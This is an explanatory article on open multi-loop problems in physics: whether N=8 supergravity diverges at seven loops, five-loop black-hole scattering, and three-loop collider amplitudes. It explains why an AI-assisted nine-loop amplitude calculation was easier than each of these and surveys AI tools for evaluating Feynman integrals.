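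His guess about six months is plausible. In Schwartz's first project, which began in December 2025, Claude once said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the 14 tasks in the first. Schwartz found that it could handle only small steps and easily lost direction. By the end of August 2026, a newer model had worked on one problem for several days with little supervision. The two projects were quite different, though, and mistakes are much easier for a program to detect with bootstrap equations than they were in Schwartz's calculation.

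## Where do the other problems he named stand?

None of the other three problems has a recipe as complete as the one for nine loops. Physicists still have to construct something first for each of them, which more computers wouldn't do, although von Hippel had written on 4gravitons that known methods and more computing power would in principle be enough for all the problems he named.

### Does N=8 supergravity diverge at seven loops?

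Gravity gets harder to control with each loop because Newton's constant G, which plays the role of the coupling, has units. Each loop adds a power of G, and the amplitude needs extra powers of momentum to keep its own units the same. Bossard and Stelle (2025), in *The Ultraviolet Problem in Supergravity*, count the powers at L loops in D spacetime dimensions as

Δ = (D − 2)L + 2

In four dimensions that makes six powers of momentum at two loops and 16 at seven. If the loop integrals diverge at large momentum, physicists have to cancel the infinity with a counterterm, a new term in the theory that has that many powers of momentum and respects the theory's symmetries. Einstein's theory without matter allows such a counterterm at two loops and does diverge there, as *N=8 Supergravity, and beyond* (2024) recounts. Supersymmetry forbids that counterterm, so supergravity can't diverge before three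 loops.

N=8 supergravity stays finite to a much higher loop order. In the table, R stands for the curvature of spacetime, which counts as two powers of momentum, and each ∂ adds one more.

| Loops | Powers of momentum | Possible counterterm | Do the known symmetries allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | R⁴ | no |
| 4 | 10 | none | – |
| 5 | 12 | ∂⁴R⁴ | no |
| 6 | 14 | ∂⁶R⁴ | no |
| 7 | 16 | ∂⁸R⁴ | yes |

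E₇₍₇₎ duality is the symmetry that excludes all three earlier counterterms. The theory has 70 scalar fields, and duality implies, roughly, that adding a constant to one of them has no physical effect. A scalar particle with zero momentum is such a constant, so an amplitude must vanish as a scalar's momentum goes to zero. Physicists calculated the amplitudes that the three counterterms would produce and found that they break this rule. At seven loops, there is a counterterm that respects both duality and supersymmetry.

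That makes a divergence possible, but its coefficient could still be zero. In supergravities with less supersymmetry, the first allowed counterterm appears at N − 1 loops (three for N=4 and four for N=5). Calculations found no divergence in either case, and nobody has found a symmetry that explains why. If N=8 follows the same pattern, it is finite at seven loops.

N=8 supergravity could still diverge at eight loops. N=4 supergravity diverges at four loops, after a possible divergence at three loops turned out to be absent, though quantum effects break that theory's duality symmetry, which complicates the comparison. Bossard and Stelle see no reasonable symmetry argument that would rule out an eight-loop divergence in N=8, and they doubt that anyone will ever calculate that order directly.

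### The five-loop test

Physicists have also tested the seven-loop counterterm indirectly, by changing the number of dimensions. The formulas for loop integrals make sense even when D is a fraction, and the integrals diverge more easily as D grows. From two loops to four, N=8 supergravity first diverges at

D = 4 + 6/L

This is the same formula as for N=4 super-Yang-Mills, which is finite in four dimensions. If it held at every loop order, supergravity would be finite too. But Björnsson and Green (2010), in *5 loops in 24/5 dimensions*, argued that the pattern should break at five loops. The counterterm ∂⁸R⁴ has 16 powers of momentum, so it becomes relevant when (D − 2)L + 2 = 16, or

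D = 2 + 14/L

This gives D = 4 at seven loops and D = 24/5 = 4.8 at five, a little below the old formula's 26/5. A five-loop calculation in 4.8 dimensions therefore tests the same counterterm.

Bern, Carrasco and colleagues (2018), in *Ultraviolet Properties of N = 8 Supergravity at Five Loops*, carried out this test in four steps:

1. **Build the integrand**, the expression under the integral signs. With ordinary Feynman diagrams it would have about 10³⁰ terms. The team instead started from the five-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills and used a "double copy", which roughly means replacing the factors that describe color with a second copy of the factors that describe momenta.
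2. **Keep only large loop momenta**, since the divergence comes from there. The outside momenta then drop out of the integrals.
3. **Relate the integrals to each other.** The team had 845,323 distinct integrals and about 3.7 million linear equations between them. They solved the system with remainders, as Claude did at nine loops, and only eight independent integrals were left.
4. **Add up what remains.** Six of the eight had coefficient zero. The other two, which equal 0.563 and 0.523 in suitable units, gave

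−402.56 × (0.563/48 + 0.523/16) ≈ −17.9

Both integrals are positive, so they can't cancel. The theory therefore diverges at five loops in 24/5 dimensions. The unexpected cancellations that remove divergences in N=4 and N=5 supergravity don't occur here.

*An Update on Perturbative N=8 Supergravity* (2014) had said that this outcome would imply a seven-loop divergence in four dimensions. Bern and colleagues are more cautious and have a good counterexample. N=4 supergravity has an R⁴ divergence at one loop in eight dimensions, but the theory is finite at three loops in four dimensions, where the same counterterm would appear. So the five-loop result makes a seven-loop divergence more plausible but doesn't prove it. No AI company seems to have announced an answer either.

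The answer would matter because most physicists expect any theory of gravity with pointlike particles to fail at high enough energies. String theorists, for instance, assume that supergravity needs strings to complete it. A divergence at seven loops would fit this view. If the coefficient were zero, an undiscovered symmetry or structure would probably be the reason, and finding it could change how physicists think about quantum gravity. A zero at seven loops wouldn't show that the theory is finite at every loop.

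### What blocks the seventh loop

Nobody has published a seven-loop integrand for N=8 supergravity. Bossard and Stelle's 2025 account of existing calculations doesn't include one at six loops either.

Bern and colleagues describe a direct seven-loop analysis as seemingly out of reach in their introduction, but in their conclusion they say it may now be possible because of a pattern in their results. The diagrams for the two surviving five-loop integrals have weights 1/48 and 1/16. The first is a cube. Removing any one of its 12 edges leaves the same four-loop diagram, with total weight 12/48 = 1/4. The second diagram also has 12 edges. Removing any one of eight of them gives a second four-loop diagram, with total weight 8/16 = 1/2, and removing any one of the other four gives a third, with total weight 4/16 = 1/4. The known four-loop answer contains these same three diagrams in the same 1:2:1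 proportions.

If this pattern continues, physicists might be able to work out which seven-loop integrals matter without building the whole integrand. An AI could help by testing candidate patterns on the lower loops. But the pattern is a conjecture, so an answer that relied on it would need other support.

Von Hippel has some experience with the remaining step, evaluating the integrals. He coauthored *D=5 maximally supersymmetric Yang-Mills theory diverges at six loops* (Bern, Carrasco and colleagues, 2013), which includes a rough estimate for seven loops. The standard numerical method would split one integral into about 160 million pieces, each taking about two seconds, for a total of almost 90,000 processor hours. That is more than five times what Claude's direct route used. A hundred such integrals would take about nine million hours, which is beyond an ordinary academic project. If only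 a few remained, as at five loops, an academic with supercomputer time could evaluate them.

The answer would be hard to check because it depends on one coefficient. An exact zero would be fairly convincing, since a mistake would usually prevent the cancellation, but a nonzero coefficient could be a real divergence or an error. At five loops, the team got the same coefficient from two integrands, although it made a simplifying assumption for one of them. It also confirmed that its method gave zero in 22/5 dimensions, where the theory should be finite, and reproduced a known divergence in N=4 super-Yang-Mills. A seven-loop calculation would need similar tests.

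### Gravitational waves: the fifth power of G

Amplitudes also describe how two black holes deflect each other as they fly past. Let M be their total mass and b the distance by which they would miss each other without gravity. In units where the speed of light is 1, the angle of deflection is

χ = χ₁(GM/b) + χ₂(GM/b)² + χ₃(GM/b)³ + …

The coefficients depend on the black holes' speed and mass ratio. The amplitude without loops gives χ₁, and each loop gives the next coefficient once physicists discard the quantum effects, which are negligible for objects this heavy. Four loops therefore give the fifth power of G, called fifth post-Minkowskian order (5PM). This expansion assumes weak gravity but works at any speed, whereas the older post-Newtonian expansion also assumes slow motion.

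Detectors like LIGO pick up waves from black holes that orbit each other and merge, so physicists have to convert results about flybys before they can compare them with a signal. David Kosower, who reviewed the subject at the field's 2026 conference, is working on ways to calculate the waves from orbiting black holes more directly, according to 4gravitons.

The four-loop coefficient has several parts, sorted by powers of the mass ratio. If one black hole is much lighter than the other, it moves through the heavier one's fixed gravitational field, and physicists can calculate its path without loops. The next part corrects for the lighter one's effect on that field. Driesse, Jakobsen and colleagues published this part in *Nature* in 2025. Zhang and Liu (2026) cite the result in *AI methods for the analytic computation of Feynman integrals* as an example of what such integrals are for. Zvi Bern's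 closing talk at the 2026 conference covered the same area of research. By then physicists had calculated some of the four-loop parts, but a few were proving difficult.

The obstacle is the integrals. The six-particle amplitude requires only nested integrals of simple expressions like dt/t, but in the black-hole problem, some integrals contain square roots of cubic or quartic polynomials, which makes them elliptic. Others involve Calabi-Yau manifolds, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the curves behind elliptic integrals. Bern also mentioned Heun integrals, which von Hippel doesn't remember anyone discussing when he was in the field. Physicists don't have a short alphabet for all these functions, so a program can't list every candidate and solve for the coefficients as Claude did.

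Bern said that the hardest of these integrals are beyond the publicly available codes. New strategies have improved the codes, but he would like physicists not to need supercomputers at all, because they will have to go to higher loops. One reason is that neutron stars, unlike black holes, are noticeably deformable. The energy of this effect is proportional to

G m²R⁵/r⁶

where R is the star's radius, r is its distance from its companion and m is the companion's mass. A neutron star is so compact that R is only a few times GM, so R⁵ counts as five more powers of G. That makes six in total, which corresponds to five loops. This is also the order von Hippel's challenge would require if four loops is the state of the art.

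What counts as the next loop is a little vague, though. At the same conference, Giulia Isabella presented a way to get some six-loop contributions from a wave equation, but von Hippel presumably wants a complete order, or at least a complete part of one.

A five-loop answer would have to agree with two simpler calculations, the post-Newtonian calculation for slow black holes and the calculation for a very light black hole near a heavy one. These are good checks, but an answer could pass both and still be wrong for fast black holes of similar mass. Physicists can also simulate such encounters numerically, though it's hard to extract a single high-order coefficient from the results.

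### Collider physics: three loops for 1% precision

Thomas Gehrmann told the 2026 conference that physicists will probably need three-loop calculations to make LHC predictions accurate to 1%. Two loops often aren't enough because the corrections can be large, as in Higgs production.

Two-loop calculations now cover many collisions in which two particles turn into three. Zhang and Liu's list includes collisions that produce three photons, three jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon), a W boson with two jets, and a Higgs boson with two bottom quarks. At three loops, most results are for collisions with no more than two outgoing particles, as in the Higgs-plus-gluon calculation by Chen, Guan and Mistlberger.

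Zhang's group and its collaborators recently made progress toward the next step by calculating all the planar integrals for six massless particles at two loops and five at three loops. The three-loop case looks like the natural collider target for an AI company, because three jets at three loops would be one loop past the current record.

Having the integrals isn't the same as having the amplitude. Carrôlo, Chicherin and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*, write a QCD amplitude as

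A = Σ cᵢⱼ Rᵢ fⱼ

The f's are functions like the ones in the hexagon amplitude, the c's are ordinary numbers, and the R's are algebraic fractions made from the momenta. The MHV amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills has only one R, which is part of the standard factor that physicists divide out, so they only have to find the c's in the bootstrap. QCD has many R's, and physicists have to know them before they can write the ansatz.

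Carrôlo and colleagues solved this for one part of the two-loop six-gluon amplitude, the terms of highest weight. When two neighboring gluons have negative helicity and the other four have positive helicity, and there are no quarks in the loops, seven R's are enough. One is the amplitude without loops. The other six are that amplitude times

−1 + 12x − 30x² + 20x³

where x is a different ratio of momentum brackets for each. The ansatz had 2,412 unknown numbers, and the rules left exactly one solution. The alphabet is much larger than in the N=4 theory, with 137 letters in the answer instead of nine.

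Von Hippel writes that bootstrapping QCD was a dream of his when he worked on the hexagon. He understood from the conference slides that none of the amplitudes were new, but Carrôlo and colleagues present their six-gluon symbol as the first. He is right that the method isn't useful for predictions yet, because it gives only the highest-weight terms. Those terms are the whole amplitude in the N=4 theory, but in QCD the lower-weight terms matter too. Carrôlo and colleagues call these the hardest question, because they involve far fewer functions but many more coefficients.

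An amplitude also isn't a finished prediction. A detector can't distinguish a collision that produces three jets from one that also produces a gluon of very low energy. Each contribution is infinite by itself, but their sum is finite. So a three-loop prediction also needs the two-loop amplitude with one extra particle, the one-loop amplitude with two, and the zero-loop amplitude with three. Gehrmann stressed this extra radiation and the need for better measurements of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Von Hippel asked only for another loop, so an amplitude would probably meet his challenge.

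Physicists can check such an amplitude because they know in advance which infinities it must contain and what it must turn into when two particles become parallel. They can also calculate the integrals numerically at specific momenta. These tests are nearly as good as the ones for the hexagon amplitude, but each takes more work.

### AI tools for the integrals

Zhang and Liu's late August 2026 talk also covers AI methods for the integrals themselves. One uses machine learning to find the letters of the symbol's alphabet. Another uses an AI agent to look for a good set of basic integrals, called a pure basis.

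A pure basis makes the integrals much easier to solve. Physicists work in 4 − 2ε dimensions, with ε very small, and differentiate the integrals with respect to a variable x made from the momenta. In a pure basis, the result has the form

∂I/∂x = ε A I

where I is the list of integrals and A is a table of simple functions that don't contain ε. Because of the ε in front, each step of the solution adds just one nested integral to the step before. Finding such a basis takes skill, and one family of six-particle integrals has 267 members. Checking a proposed basis is much easier, since you only have to differentiate it and see whether ε factors out. The task therefore suits an AI agent for the same reason as the nine-loop problem did, and a better tool for it could help with both collider physics and gravitational waves.

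### Why the nine-loop amplitude was the most accessible

| Problem | Complete published recipe? | Exact linear algebra? | Is a wrong answer easy to detect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-particle amplitude at nine loops | yes | almost entirely | yes |
| N=8 supergravity at seven loops | no, the integrand is missing | only after someone builds the integrand | not very, the answer is one coefficient |
| Gravitational waves at five loops | no, even some four-loop integrals are unfinished | only until the final integrals | partly, in special limits |
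| Three jets at three loops | partly, the planar integrals exist | mostly, but the R's have to be found | fairly, with more work |

All four problems involve large systems of linear equations. The supergravity team solved one with 845,323 unknowns in 2018, about 11 times as many as Claude had left in its form-factor route, so the size of the equations doesn't explain why Claude could do the nine-loop problem. In a bootstrap, the solution to the equations is already the symbol of the amplitude, but in the supergravity and gravitational-wave problems, it leaves a shorter list of integrals that someone still has to evaluate. Researchers also can't write down the supergravity equations until they have the integrand.

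Von Hippel also notes on 4gravitons that the nine-loop problem was "particularly easy to verify". A company that announced a seven-loop divergence in supergravity, for example, would find it much harder to convince physicists.

The other problems would also be better tests of whether AI can overcome a shortage of computing power. Bern's complaint about supercomputers concerns calculations physicists are trying to do now, and the integrals slow them down even when the code exists.
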